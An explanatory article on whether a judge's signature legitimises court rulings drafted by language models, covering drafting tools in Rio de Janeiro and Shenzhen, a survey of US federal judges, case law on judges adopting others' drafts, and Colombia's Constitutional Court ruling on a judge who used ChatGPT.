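# Human Validation of Machine-Drafted Court Decisions: Does a Judge's Signature Make the Ruling Legitimate?

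## How does a machine come to draft a court decision?

A machine-drafted decision is a court ruling that software wrote, in whole or in part, before a judge issued it. Judges have long worked from templates and standard paragraphs, but language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can write a full ruling on the facts of a particular case within minutes. Courts in Brazil and China have built drafting systems on such models, and judges elsewhere use commercial products. The usual safeguard is validation, in which a judge reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and adopts it, normally by signing. A judge who signs a draft without reading it closely enough to tell whether it should be rejected is rubber-stamping it. Whether a signature turns the machine's text into a judge's decision depends on what the law requires a decision to be and on what the judge did before signing.

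### What makes up a judicial decision

In a small claim for debt, for example, a lender sues a borrower for $10,000. The borrower answers that he has already repaid $4,000 in cash and files a handwritten receipt. The lender replies that the receipt is for another loan.

The case must come before a judge who is competent, meaning the law gives that court power over claims of this type and size, and impartial, meaning the judge has no stake in the result. Both sides must have a hearing, in person or on paper, so that the borrower learns what the lender alleges and can answer it. The judge then deliberates, usually in private, and decides what happened and how the law applies. Next, the judge gives reasons, which the code-based civil-law systems of continental Europe and Latin America call the motivation. Here they would explain why the judge believed or disbelieved the receipt. The ruling closes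 with its operative part, which orders the borrower to pay $6,000 or $10,000. A signature or seal authenticates the document, and the court publishes it or at least delivers it to the parties.

Legal systems weigh these elements differently. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal but does not mention reasons. The European Court of Human Rights has read a duty to give reasons into the article, but judges need to answer only the arguments that could change the outcome. Brazil's constitution goes further and makes an unreasoned decision void. Its code of civil procedure requires a report of the proceedings, a reasoning and an operative part, although small-claims judges may omit the report. An English judge can give reasons aloud at the end of the hearing, and the order that follows carries the court's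 seal. American juries ordinarily give no reasons, and in the US federal courts a clerk can enter judgment for a fixed sum against a debtor who never responds. A good text meets much of what a valid decision requires, whoever composed it, if the law puts most of its weight on the written reasons. If the law gives equal weight to the judge's own deliberation, the same text may hide the fact that the judge deliberated too little.

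### From case file to draft

A language model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit that writing well. To produce a draft, the model takes everything in front of it, the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If c stands for the context and x₁ to xₙ for the tokens of the draft, the probability of the whole draft is a product:

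P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During training, the model learns how judgments are generally written. Whatever makes the draft a judgment in this case must come through c.

Much of a court drafting tool's work is assembling that context. The tool pulls the documents from the case-management system and converts scans into text. If the file is too long for the model to read at once, the tool searches for passages relevant to the request. It then adds an instruction, such as "write the reasoning", and often an earlier ruling as a template. In the debt claim, the context would hold the loan agreement, the two parties' pleadings and the receipt. When the draft reaches the words "the defendant still owes", both $6,000 and $10,000 have some probability. Having the receipt in the context makes $6,000 more likely. If the receipt is missing because its scan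 was illegible, $10,000 may become almost certain, and the sentence will read just as well.

The same mechanism explains invented authorities. Where a precedent would fit in a judgment, a model can make one up, with a plausible name, court and year. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, a comparison of the Brazilian, Chinese and American courts, attribute such "hallucinations" to several causes, including poor training data and designs that favour plausible patterns over factual accuracy. They add that the software samples its tokens with some randomness, so the same file and instruction can yield different drafts. Tying the output to documents that the reader can open reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the draft can still misdescribe a document it links to.

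Some of these errors are harder for a judge to catch than others. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A judge can check the draft for an invented precedent or a misquoted receipt, but to find a precedent or receipt that the draft leaves out, the judge has to redo the work that the tool was meant to save. Williams also cites older tests in which general-purpose models answered 58 to 82 percent of questions about case law incorrectly, while commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent. Models have changed so much since then that these figures are out of date, but omissions remain hard to detect even at a much lower error rate.

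### Four degrees of help

The share of the judge's work that the machine does varies widely. In the lightest case, the model condenses the debt file into a one-page summary, and the judge decides and writes alone. The summary still influences which parts of the file the judge examines. If it records that the borrower "disputes the amount" but omits the receipt, a judge who relies on it will not know there is a receipt to assess.

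A judge may also write the whole ruling and ask the model to shorten the sentences, correct the grammar and put the paragraphs in the customary order. The outcome and reasons are then the judge's own, but the edits risk small changes in meaning. For example, a model can easily replace "The borrower has not proved that the receipt concerns this loan" with "The receipt concerns another loan" because the second reads better. The first is a statement about the burden of proof while the second is a finding of fact, and the difference could matter on appeal.

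More is at stake when the judge supplies only the result. Suppose she reads the file, hears the parties, and concludes that the borrower did repay $4,000. She tells the model to order payment of $6,000 and treat the receipt as genuine, and it writes two pages of justification. The decision is hers, but the model wrote the published reasons to support it, and they may include grounds she never considered. If she had typed $10,000, the model could have justified that just as smoothly. A judge who writes her own reasons sometimes finds that her reasoning fails and changes her mind. When the model writes the reasons, she has to get that check from reading the draft.

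Finally, a court may give the model the file and ask it to propose a judgment, leaving the outcome open. The model might return an order to pay $6,000, with reasons, which the judge then accepts, amends or refuses. If the judge has already studied the file, she can use the proposal as a second opinion. If she starts from the proposal, she can check it only against the model's own account of the case unless she reads the file too.

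The finished ruling may look the same whether the judge wrote it, told the machine what result to reach, or merely agreed with the machine's draft. A reader who sees an order for $6,000 and two pages on the receipt cannot tell from the text which of these happened.

### Court-built systems in Rio de Janeiro and Shenzhen

Heavy caseloads give Brazil's courts an obvious motive to build such tools. Ferrari and colleagues report that about 83.8 million cases were pending in 2023 and that the average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or roughly 8.6 final rulings per working day. Judges began using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on their own, often through personal subscriptions, before most courts provided any such tools.

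The state court of Rio de Janeiro (TJRJ) responded with an assistant called ASSIS. According to the minutes of its AI committee, *Ata de Reunião Nº 01/2024* (2024), the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o at an estimated 6 reais per case, and a pilot was to cover 54 small-claims courts. The aim was to cut drafting time from hours to minutes. At the same meeting, the committee's chair repeated the court's guidance that judges should not upload case data to private AI applications and should wait for the court's own tools. The official who presented ASSIS assured the members that it would never judge a claim and could write the operative part only after the judge had decided what position to take.

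TJRJ's user manual, *Guia Rápido do Usuário*, sets out the steps. The user logs in with a court account and enters a case number. ASSIS fetches the documents, but stops if the case is under seal. The user then chooses between a free request and one based on a model ruling. Model rulings come from a personal folder of past decisions, and ASSIS can suggest up to three from similar cases. With either choice, a notice of responsibility appears, with a reminder to read and review the answers carefully. The user clicks to accept it and can tick a box to hide it for the rest of that case. On the next screen, first-instance users have buttons for writing the report, writing the reasoning and listing the facts. The draft appears with links to its source documents, and the user can copy it or ask for another version.

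For the operative part, the user has to state the result on every claim. In the manual's example, the user tells ASSIS to allow the claim in part and award 10,000 reais, based on the report and reasoning already generated ("gerados"). The reasoning can therefore exist before anyone has typed in a result. According to the manual, a draft based on a model ruling will also reproduce that ruling's style, context and decisions. Suppose the judge in the debt claim picks an earlier case in which the lender won in full and clicks the button for the reasoning. She may then be reading an argument for $10,000 before she has made up her mind about the receipt. Choosing the model ruling is arguably itself a judicial choice, which a careful judge will make after reading the file. But a judge who accepts the suggested model and generates the reasoning before deciding gets something close to a proposed outcome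 from a tool that its developers presented as only carrying out instructions.

Omissions can also enter at this stage. ASSIS cannot process documents that are locked with a password or protected against copying, so it flags the case in a status list and writes the draft without them.

No step in the manual involves a signature. Users copy and paste the text out of ASSIS, and the manual relies on judges to review and validate it "rigorously" afterwards. Users click the notice of responsibility before the draft exists, so the click shows only that they promised to review it. In August 2025, TJRJ was planning an add-on to check precedents and alert the user.

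Other Brazilian courts use tools that vary in scope. Ferrari and colleagues describe Logos, which helps the Superior Court of Justice draft rulings, and ChatJT, which the labour courts use to keep their rulings in line with precedent. The Supreme Court uses MARIA for the narrower task of drafting summaries and headnotes, the short abstracts that precede an opinion. The justices then edit and validate these drafts.

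The best-described system in China is the one that the Shenzhen courts began using in June 2024. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models*, call it arguably the first systematic use of a language model by a court to generate opinions. They found that judges regularly make an initial decision, have the model generate reasoning to support it, and then revise that reasoning into the final judgment.

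However, the software is at work well before that initial decision. According to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, an article on a news site from Shenzhen's province, the system analyses the facts, picks out the key issues and retrieves similar judgments. During the hearing, it records what the parties say and flags ambiguities. Fu Luqi, a Shenzhen judge, recalled a complex case in which it found inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which led to further questions at the trial and helped to settle a long dispute in one sitting. This help is valuable, since a tired judge might have missed the inconsistencies, but it also means that the judge who "decides first" is deciding a case the software has already sorted into issues. Liu and Li worry instead that reasons generated to support a judge's initial decision will reinforce what the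 judge already believed and amplify errors. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

Zhao Juhua, the president of Shenzhen's intermediate court, described the signature to reporters in terms of responsibility. Judges review and modify the generated documents, make the ruling, and answer for it. Liu and Li expect the sequence they observed to last however good the technology becomes, because accountability stays with the judge. 孟 and 刘 (2026) are less confident in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a more recent guide to the use of AI agents that the same court helped to prepare. They warn that core judicial powers could pass improperly to software that plans its own steps and calls on other programs to complete a task, leaving the judge's role hollow. Formal accountability would not prevent that, since a judge can remain answerable for a decision that someone or something else has in substance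 made.

Elsewhere in China, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that a judge in Kunshan, near Shanghai, used AI to generate more than 70 percent of a draft judgment after the hearing. The dispute concerned a property manager's duty of safety. The University of Cologne's *AI for China's Courts* (2026) describes a national model, Faxin, which is managed by a publishing arm of the court system. Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest developed it on a base derived from Alibaba's Qwen model.

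Accounts of how much freedom Faxin leaves judges seem to conflict. Ferrari and colleagues, who rely on published documents and secondary literature for China, report that it triggers a supervisory review whenever a judge departs from its recommendation, and that the record feeds into the judge's performance assessment. Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a judge who has to justify every departure still has the legal power to decide, even though agreeing with the machine becomes easier.

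### How many judges use these tools

The largest figures come from Shenzhen. Newsgd reported in 2024 that the courts there had used the system in 95 percent of civil, commercial and administrative cases, and that preparing a document took less than five minutes instead of an hour. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports 744 cases per judge in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 above the provincial average. Dozens of other Chinese cities are to receive the system. The court that built the tool supplied these numbers. The 95 percent figure covers everything the system does, from filing to drafting, so it is not the share of judgments written by machine. The one-year rise in output does not show how much of the increase the software caused, or whether the rulings were as good as before.

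In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), an independent survey of United States judges, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues drew a random sample of 502 from a list of 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, taking the same proportion from each group. They sent out a questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3 percent) answered. In Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), Linna said it was, to the team's knowledge, the first study on this subject to use a random sample of federal judges.

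| Reported use of AI in judicial work | Share of responding judges |
|---|---|
| At least one listed tool, however rarely | about 62% |
| Weekly or daily | 22.4% |
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Most of these judges had tried AI, but very few said they let it write anything that goes into the record. The 1.8 percent who reported using it for drafting were two of the 110 people who answered that question, and the category includes orders and jury instructions as well as judgments. Even if the respondents were a perfect random sample, the true share could plausibly be as high as about 6 percent.

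The judges who replied may well not be representative. Jaitley and colleagues caution that judges who were strongly interested in AI, or uncomfortable revealing their use of it, may have been more or less likely to reply, and that respondents tend to give answers that make them look good. Only six appeals judges took part. Some replies were also inconsistent. Of the 51 percent who ticked "I don't use AI in my work", fifteen judges had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them every week. The answers also date from December 2025, and the field moves quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that by March 2026 federal judges were trying out AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings.

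The survey may undercount AI use by judges' staff more than use by the judges themselves. American judges commonly have law clerks, young lawyers who do research and often write first drafts. For nearly every use on the list, the judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underestimate their staff's use than to overestimate it. Some judges said they did not know whether the people in their chambers used AI at all, and about a quarter had no official policy on AI use. One judge described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched; ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

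## What did a judge's signature prove before AI?

Judges signed opinions drafted by other people long before AI. When an American law clerk writes the first draft of an opinion, the parties never learn which sentences are the judge's own. Courts treat this use of clerks as normal. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) quotes a judgment in which Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin of Canada listed paragraphs from "a helpful law clerk" among the borrowings that do not in themselves make a proceeding unfair. A losing party would also struggle to appeal over a clerk's draft, because chambers keep those drafts confidential.

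Judges also sign text written by the winning side's lawyer. At the end of an American hearing, the judge may announce the result and ask that lawyer to draft the order. Carlton Fields' *The Adoption of Proposed Orders Verbatim*, a law firm's guide to the subject, describes proposed orders as ubiquitous and notes that appeals courts do not usually reverse a ruling just because the judge signed one unchanged.

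Courts tolerate lawyers' drafting of some documents more than others. In the debt claim, an order to pay $10,000 only records a result that the judge has announced. Findings of fact settle what happened, for example that the receipt belonged to another loan, and an opinion explains why the judge believed one side. In Chicopee v. Kendall, a 1961 patent case excerpted in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a federal appeals court accepted that a judge may adopt a party's proposed findings. But it found no authority for letting a party's lawyer write the opinion, and said that a judge who allows this fails "to perform his judicial function". The appeals judges then decided the case themselves because the patent was clearly invalid.

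### Drafts by the winning party: Anderson and Bright

The leading American case on judges using findings drafted by the winning side's lawyer is Anderson v. Bessemer City (1985). The North Carolina city passed over the only female applicant for recreation director and hired a man, and she sued for sex discrimination. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the trial judge heard witnesses for two days, issued a short memorandum explaining why she had won, and asked her lawyer to expand it into detailed findings. The city objected at length to the lawyer's draft, and the lawyer replied. The judge then issued findings that differed considerably from the draft.

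The appeals court distrusted findings made in this way, scrutinised them closely and reversed. The Supreme Court restored the schoolteacher's victory. Justice Byron White wrote, in a passage that LLRX reprints, that even if a judge adopts a party's proposals verbatim, "the findings are those of the court", and appeal judges may overturn them only if they are firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake. This rule went further than the case required, since the judge had not copied the draft. White also cited the memorandum, the city's chance to object and the rewriting as evidence that the findings were the judge's "own considered conclusions". Later courts have had to decide which of these two lines of reasoning matters more.

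The facts were much worse in *Bright v. Westmoreland* (2004), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. A man on probation had murdered John Bright's daughter, and Bright sued the county, its probation officers and others. By Bright's account, which the defendants did not dispute, before his written response was due, the trial judge said at a conference that he planned to dismiss the claims. The judge asked the defendants for a statement of their position, and they sent a complete opinion. He struck out one sentence, added a section on the murderer, tidied the style and signed it. The opinion dismissed some of the claims under a state immunity law that the defendants had not raised in their motions.

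Bright's lawyer mentioned all this in a single footnote, but the appeals court decided the case on this issue alone. It asked the defendants' lawyers for their draft, which was not in the court file, and printed it beside the judge's opinion. It reversed for two reasons. First, opinions differ from findings because they show the parties that the judge "actively wrestled" with their arguments. Second, even for findings, the record must contain some evidence of the judge's independent judgment, and here the sequence of events suggested that he had not exercised it. The court did not decide whether the claims should be dismissed. It told the judge to reconsider them and, if he dismissed them again, to explain why.

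A year later, in a case that LLRX also excerpts, the same appeals court accepted that it had to follow Anderson when a judge had copied findings and conclusions of law, but it still required evidence of independent judgment.

### Copied submissions: Crinion and Cojocaru

In May 2013, senior courts in England and Canada each ruled on a case in which the judge had copied from the winning side, though no one had asked the judge to sign anything. In the English case, Crinion v IG Markets, a father and son from Dublin owed a trading firm more than €2 million. According to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*, the father argued that his son had no authority to set up and run an account for him, and both sides eventually accepted that someone had forged a signature on the power of attorney. The trial judge still found for the firm. UK Human Rights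 Blog's *Electronic plagiarism* (2013) reports that he made his judgment by editing the Word file of the firm's closing submissions, and that 94 percent of the content came from the firm's lawyer. The Irish Times reported that the Crinions' appeal challenged only the copying, not the decision on the underlying claims.

The appeal failed because the appeal judges found just enough of the trial judge's own material to show that he had engaged with the defence. Lord Justice Underhill still called the copying "thoroughly bad practice" and said he had never seen a judgment based entirely on one side's submissions. According to New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), a judge may use a lawyer's text, with acknowledgment, even for the reasoning that decides the case, but must make clear that he or she has considered the other side and judged independently. Sir Stephen Sedley,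 another of the appeal judges, thought a reasoned judgment was mainly meant to explain to the losers why they had lost. Slaw quotes his view that such copying reflects poorly on the courts even if every copied word matches what the judge thought.

The Canadian case was about a child, Eric Cojocaru, who suffered brain damage when his mother's uterus ruptured during labour. The trial judge held three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about $4 million. BC Injury Law's *The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying* cites the Supreme Court's count that 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs came from the family's submissions. The provincial appeal court split. The majority ordered a new trial because it thought copying on this scale was enough to show that the judge had not decided independently. The dissenting judge found the copying troubling but, as York University's *Supreme Court of Canada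 condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports, held that the evidence had not displaced the presumption that judges act with integrity.

In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed with the lower court's dissent. Both sides accepted that the reasons explained the result well enough for an appeal, so McLachlin treated the complaint as one about process. She asked whether a reasonable person aware of all the circumstances would conclude that the judge "did not put her mind to" the facts, arguments and issues, or did not decide them independently and impartially. The court found it enough that this judge had rejected some of the family's submissions, changed the damages they asked for and stated his final conclusions in his own words.

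The judgment passed the court's test for a fair process but turned out to be wrong about most of the defendants. On the merits, the court dismissed the claims against four of the five, largely because the evidence did not show that their alleged mistakes had caused the injury. Double Aspect's *What They Said* (2013), a blog commentary on the ruling, raises the possibility that the copying led to these errors, since appeal courts rarely find mistakes of fact so serious. One case cannot establish that, and judges who write every word themselves also misread evidence.

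### Officials who sign: Morgan and Pintarich

The US Supreme Court had faced the problem decades earlier, in cases about administrative orders. In Morgan v. United States (1936), the Secretary of Agriculture had signed an order capping the fees of livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the decision-maker must consider the evidence and arguments. Subordinates could collect, sift and analyse the testimony, but the Secretary had to reach the conclusion himself.

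By the time the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary in court about how much of the record he had studied and which subordinates he had consulted. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, because courts do not cross-examine judges about how they reached a decision and should show officials the same respect. Under the two rulings, the official must consider the case personally, but the losing party normally cannot ask whether he did. In 1971 the court allowed such questioning of officials on a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Frankfurter based officials' protection from questioning on the protection judges already had, so a litigant who suspects that a judge signed unread text will find it at least as hard to question the judge.

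A tax case, the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), comes closer to machine drafting. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official entered some details into a template system, which generated a letter and sent it out in the Deputy Commissioner's name. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. The official had not read the letter and meant only to arrange payment of the tax while the office considered the interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later agreed to waive only a small part of the interest.

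All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich's reading of the letter, that it settled the whole debt, but he still lost. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for the letter to express. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

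Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the majority's definition might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since Australian agencies already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk. He said a court should ask whether an authorised official had acted within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. He compared the official to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs and sends it unchecked. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown whatever it had published by pointing to what its staff had really been thinking. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted this because of how far officials and automated systems now depended on each other.

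The dissent is persuasive on fairness, because the government was using its own official's carelessness against a man who had relied on the letter. Similarly, if the borrower in the debt claim gets a ruling for $6,000 and relies on it, the lender might later argue that the judge never read the draft and so never decided anything. But court orders are better protected than the letter was. As Kerr noted, an order is a decision even if it does not express what the judge intended, and it stands until someone corrects or appeals it. Pintarich is also a poor match for most rubber-stamping. The official did not know that the letter dealt with the interest, whereas a judge who skims a draft and signs it usually knows who wins and has accepted that result, even if with little thought.

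### The reasons test and the process test

The courts in these cases took two approaches. Under the reasons test, a court asks whether the published reasons address the arguments, rest on the evidence and support the result. If they do, it does not matter who wrote them. White's rule about verbatim findings is the clearest statement of this approach. Under the process test, the court also asks whether the judge in fact made the decision. Bright and Cojocaru both apply that test but reach opposite results, and the Pintarich majority took a similar approach to officials.

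The tests give different results when the text is good but the judge did little, or when the judge worked hard and the text is bad. The second happened in Andre v. Bendix, a 1985 appeal excerpted by LLRX. The trial judge had adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including its typographical errors. He had also changed it in about 94 places, which convinced the appeal judges that he had read it. They still agreed that the loser should have a new trial, because the findings were inadequate. In Bright, by contrast, the court reversed without asking whether the copied opinion was right.

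The case for the reasons test is largely practical. Appeal judges have the text and the record but cannot know what a colleague was thinking, and the 1941 Morgan ruling discourages them from trying to find out. In the comments beneath the Slaw report, its writer, David Cheifetz, asked why courts that accept a jury's unexplained verdict when the evidence can support it should distrust a judge who adopts one side's explanation. The comparison arguably helps opponents of the test more. Courts trust a jury's verdict because the jurors sat through the trial, heard both sides and deliberated together, and nobody would accept a verdict from jurors who had signed it without attending.

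The best argument for the process test is the purpose of giving reasons. In Cormier v. Carty, a 1980 case in LLRX's collection, the highest court of Massachusetts said findings are required to improve the judge's decision by making the judge articulate it at the time, to assure the parties that someone has considered their claims, and to tell an appeal court what the decision rests on. A ghostwritten text can inform an appeal court well. But it improves the decision only if the judge tests the text as hard as she would have tested her own, and it reassures the parties only as long as they do not know who wrote it. In a passage quoted by BC Injury Law, McLachlin similarly said that putting reasons into one's own words helps to ensure that one has considered the issues. But she treated this as good practice, and a judge's failure to follow it does not by itself justify overturning the decision.

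Cormier also offers a compromise. According to Justia's *Cormier v. Carty*, findings that a judge adopts from a party remain "formally his", but the appeal court must examine them more strictly if they lack a "badge of personal analysis". The court then does not have to decide what the judge was thinking, but appeals take longer. In Anderson, five years later, the Supreme Court saw no need for stricter review of findings that were the judge's own considered conclusions.

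### What rebuts the presumption that the judge did the work

Courts start by assuming that a judge did what the signature implies. Canadian courts call this the presumption of judicial integrity and impartiality, and under Cojocaru the losing party can rebut it only with "cogent evidence". Slaw quotes McLachlin's examples, including unintelligible reasons, a decision issued before the lawyers had made submissions on an important issue, and a judge overheard promising to find for one side regardless of the evidence. Extensive copying also counts as evidence but is not enough by itself.

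The presumption is strong but can be rebutted. In Sorger v. Bank of Nova Scotia (1998), according to a comment on Slaw, Ontario's appeal court set aside a judgment copied from a lawyer's arguments because nothing indicated that the judge had tried to consider the case fairly or decide it independently. The proof was more direct in an American appeal cited in the Andre opinion in LLRX, where the court vacated an injunction because the trial judge had not read the findings he entered as his own.

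The evidence is usually circumstantial, and much of it comes from the text of the ruling. In Jefferson v. Upton (2010), also discussed in LLRX, a Georgia court rejected a prisoner's challenge in an order that the state's lawyers had drafted at the judge's request. The order discussed statements by someone who had never testified. The US Supreme Court sent the case back for lower courts to decide whether the findings deserved the usual presumption of correctness. It noted that it had never decided whether a judge may lawfully adopt findings that the judge privately requested from one side, that the other side had no chance to criticise, or that contain signs the judge might not have read them.

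Small departures from the draft can save a judgment. In a North Dakota divorce case in the same collection, the trial judge adopted the husband's brief as the court's opinion. The state's supreme court disapproved, but it was reassured that the judge had added a ruling on the insurance money for a damaged car, which suggested that he was "doing his own thinking". That is thin evidence, as a judge's edits generally are. They show that the judge read the draft, but it is harder to infer from them whether she examined it closely enough to have been able to reject it.

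Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. When the record doesn't show how the judge worked, Canadian law favours the judgment, while the Third Circuit counts that gap against a judgment that copies a party's findings, because it wants evidence of independent judgment.

### Comparing a machine's draft with a clerk's or a party's

Defenders of machine drafting can argue that if a judge may sign an opinion drafted by a clerk, she may also sign one drafted by a program. The usual answer is that the judge supervises the clerk. She hires him, explains the result she wants, and can ask why the draft ignores the receipt. A clerk who has read the file can warn her that the result does not hold up. Clerks also owe duties of confidentiality, must stay out of cases in which they have a conflict of interest, and can lose their jobs. A language model owes no duties and cannot be disciplined.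 If the judge asks why it left out the receipt, the explanation it generates may have little to do with the actual cause.

The weakness in this answer is that courts assume judges supervise their clerks and almost never check. Double Aspect criticised Cojocaru on this point, arguing that judges who leave the writing to clerks need not fear correction on appeal. Anyone who would void a machine-drafted decision because the judge did too little should explain why a clerk-drafted one with equally little input from the judge can stand. Speed is a partial explanation. A clerk may need days to write a draft, which gives the judge time to study the file, while a program can produce drafts faster than she can read them.

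A party's draft also differs from a machine's because everyone knows it is partisan. A careful judge reads it with suspicion, and the opponent in Anderson could attack it before the judge adopted any of it. ABlawg (2012), writing before the Supreme Court ruled in Cojocaru, observed that copying exclusively from one side had raised issues of bias in that case that another copy-and-paste judgment had not. A machine's draft is safer to copy from in this respect, since a program has no client. But it can still lean towards one side, for instance if the software could not read the borrower's scanned receipt, and a judge is not on guard against a draft that looks neutral. The borrower cannot object to the draft either, since he sees only the signed ruling.

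The older cases also depended on comparing documents. The Crinions could show that 94 percent of the judgment came from their opponent because they had the opponent's submissions, and the appeal judges in Bright could print the two opinions together. Sedley remarked, in a passage on UK Human Rights Blog, that information technology had made such copying "seductively easy" and also "embarrassingly easy to demonstrate". Using a language model's text is still easy, but it is much harder to demonstrate, because the model produces new sentences and the court file may contain no original to compare them with. The parties may find a clue only if something is left in by mistake, such as the chatbot's remark in a ruling in the Argentine province of Chubut or the invented cases in the American divorce order in Shahid v. Esaam.

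Without such a clue, the presumption of integrity will usually protect a machine-drafted decision even if the judge never read it. If courts applied the Third Circuit's demand for evidence to machine drafts as well as party drafts, judges would have to leave some trace of their own work. A judge can easily do this by announcing the decision and the reasoning in open court before anyone drafts the text, which is one of the signs of independent judgment that LLRX gathers from the case law and scholarship.

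## Is a judgment void because a machine wrote part of it?

Courts in Colombia and Argentina have ruled on this question in cases where there was proof that a judge had used a chatbot. The Colombian judge disclosed his use and printed the chatbot's answers in his ruling, which the Constitutional Court let stand in 2024. In the Argentine province of Chubut, a judge mistakenly left a line of chatbot output in a criminal conviction. An appeal chamber annulled the conviction in October 2025, and the province's highest court reversed the annulment five months later. All three courts agreed that a machine may not decide a case, but the two Chubut courts disagreed about what should happen when nobody can tell whether it did.

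### ChatGPT in a Colombian health case

The Corte Constitucional de Colombia's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) describes a tutela, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights, that a mother in Cartagena brought on behalf of her young son. He has autism and needs regular therapy, and the family lives in extreme poverty. She wanted the health insurer to waive patient fees, cover transport to the therapies and guarantee comprehensive treatment. In December 2022 a municipal judge granted the waiver and the transport. The insurer appealed, and on 30 January 2023 a circuit judge upheld the ruling.

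The circuit judge first explained why the fees kept the boy from getting care. He then announced that he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted", put four questions to ChatGPT 3.5, and copied the questions and answers into the judgment. He asked whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant tutelas in such cases, whether charging the fee is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. The answers supported his result, but one wrongly traced the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, a national development plan. The judge had written that AI would save drafting time once he had checked its information, but he missed this mistake.

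The Constitutional Court initially passed over the case and took it up only after two of its judges and the national ombudsman's office pressed for a review. A three-judge panel then asked whether a judge or an AI had issued the decision, and whether its reasons were genuine or the product of hallucination and bias.

Everyone has a right to their "natural judge", the court to which the law gave the case in advance, and the panel first held that this judge must be human. If an AI takes the decision without a judge's own assessment, the decision is invalid. A judge also violates the right by using AI to replace the reasoning needed to interpret the facts, assess the evidence, or reach or justify the result. The panel accepted AI for managing cases, finding precedents, and correcting or summarising text under supervision. It disclosed in its footnotes that staff used DeepL to translate foreign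 sources.

### How the Constitutional Court looked for the judge's own reasoning

The Court ordered the judge to testify so it could find out whether ChatGPT had replaced his reasoning. He insisted that he had already decided the case and had consulted ChatGPT afterwards, as just another work tool.

On 8 March 2024, the Court also had three staff members put the judge's questions to ChatGPT 3.5 again, from separate devices and accounts. One used his wording, one added that the user was a Colombian labour judge, and one posed as a law student. The circuit judge had received a plain yes to his question about the exemption. The same wording now produced a statement that exemptions vary by country. When the prompt mentioned a Colombian labour judge, the output discussed Colombian law but made the exemption depend on factors such as the type of disability and the family's finances.

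The experiment showed that ChatGPT's answers were unstable and that the confident "yes" the judge received was unreliable. It could not show whether he had relied on that answer. The staff also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision, and the Court took its negative answer as a sign that the tool can identify its own limits. That is weak evidence, since a language model produces statements about itself the same way it produces any other text.

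The Court based its decision on when the circuit judge had used ChatGPT. In the judgment, he had stated his thesis, set out the constitutional provisions, identified a precedent with the same facts and applied it to the boy before turning to the tool. This sequence matched his testimony, so the Court held that the ruling had "complete validity" even though he had used ChatGPT improperly. He had not explained how it worked or what its limits were, he had in effect asked it how to resolve the case, and he had included inaccurate information. He had, however, kept the boy's name and medical history out of his questions.

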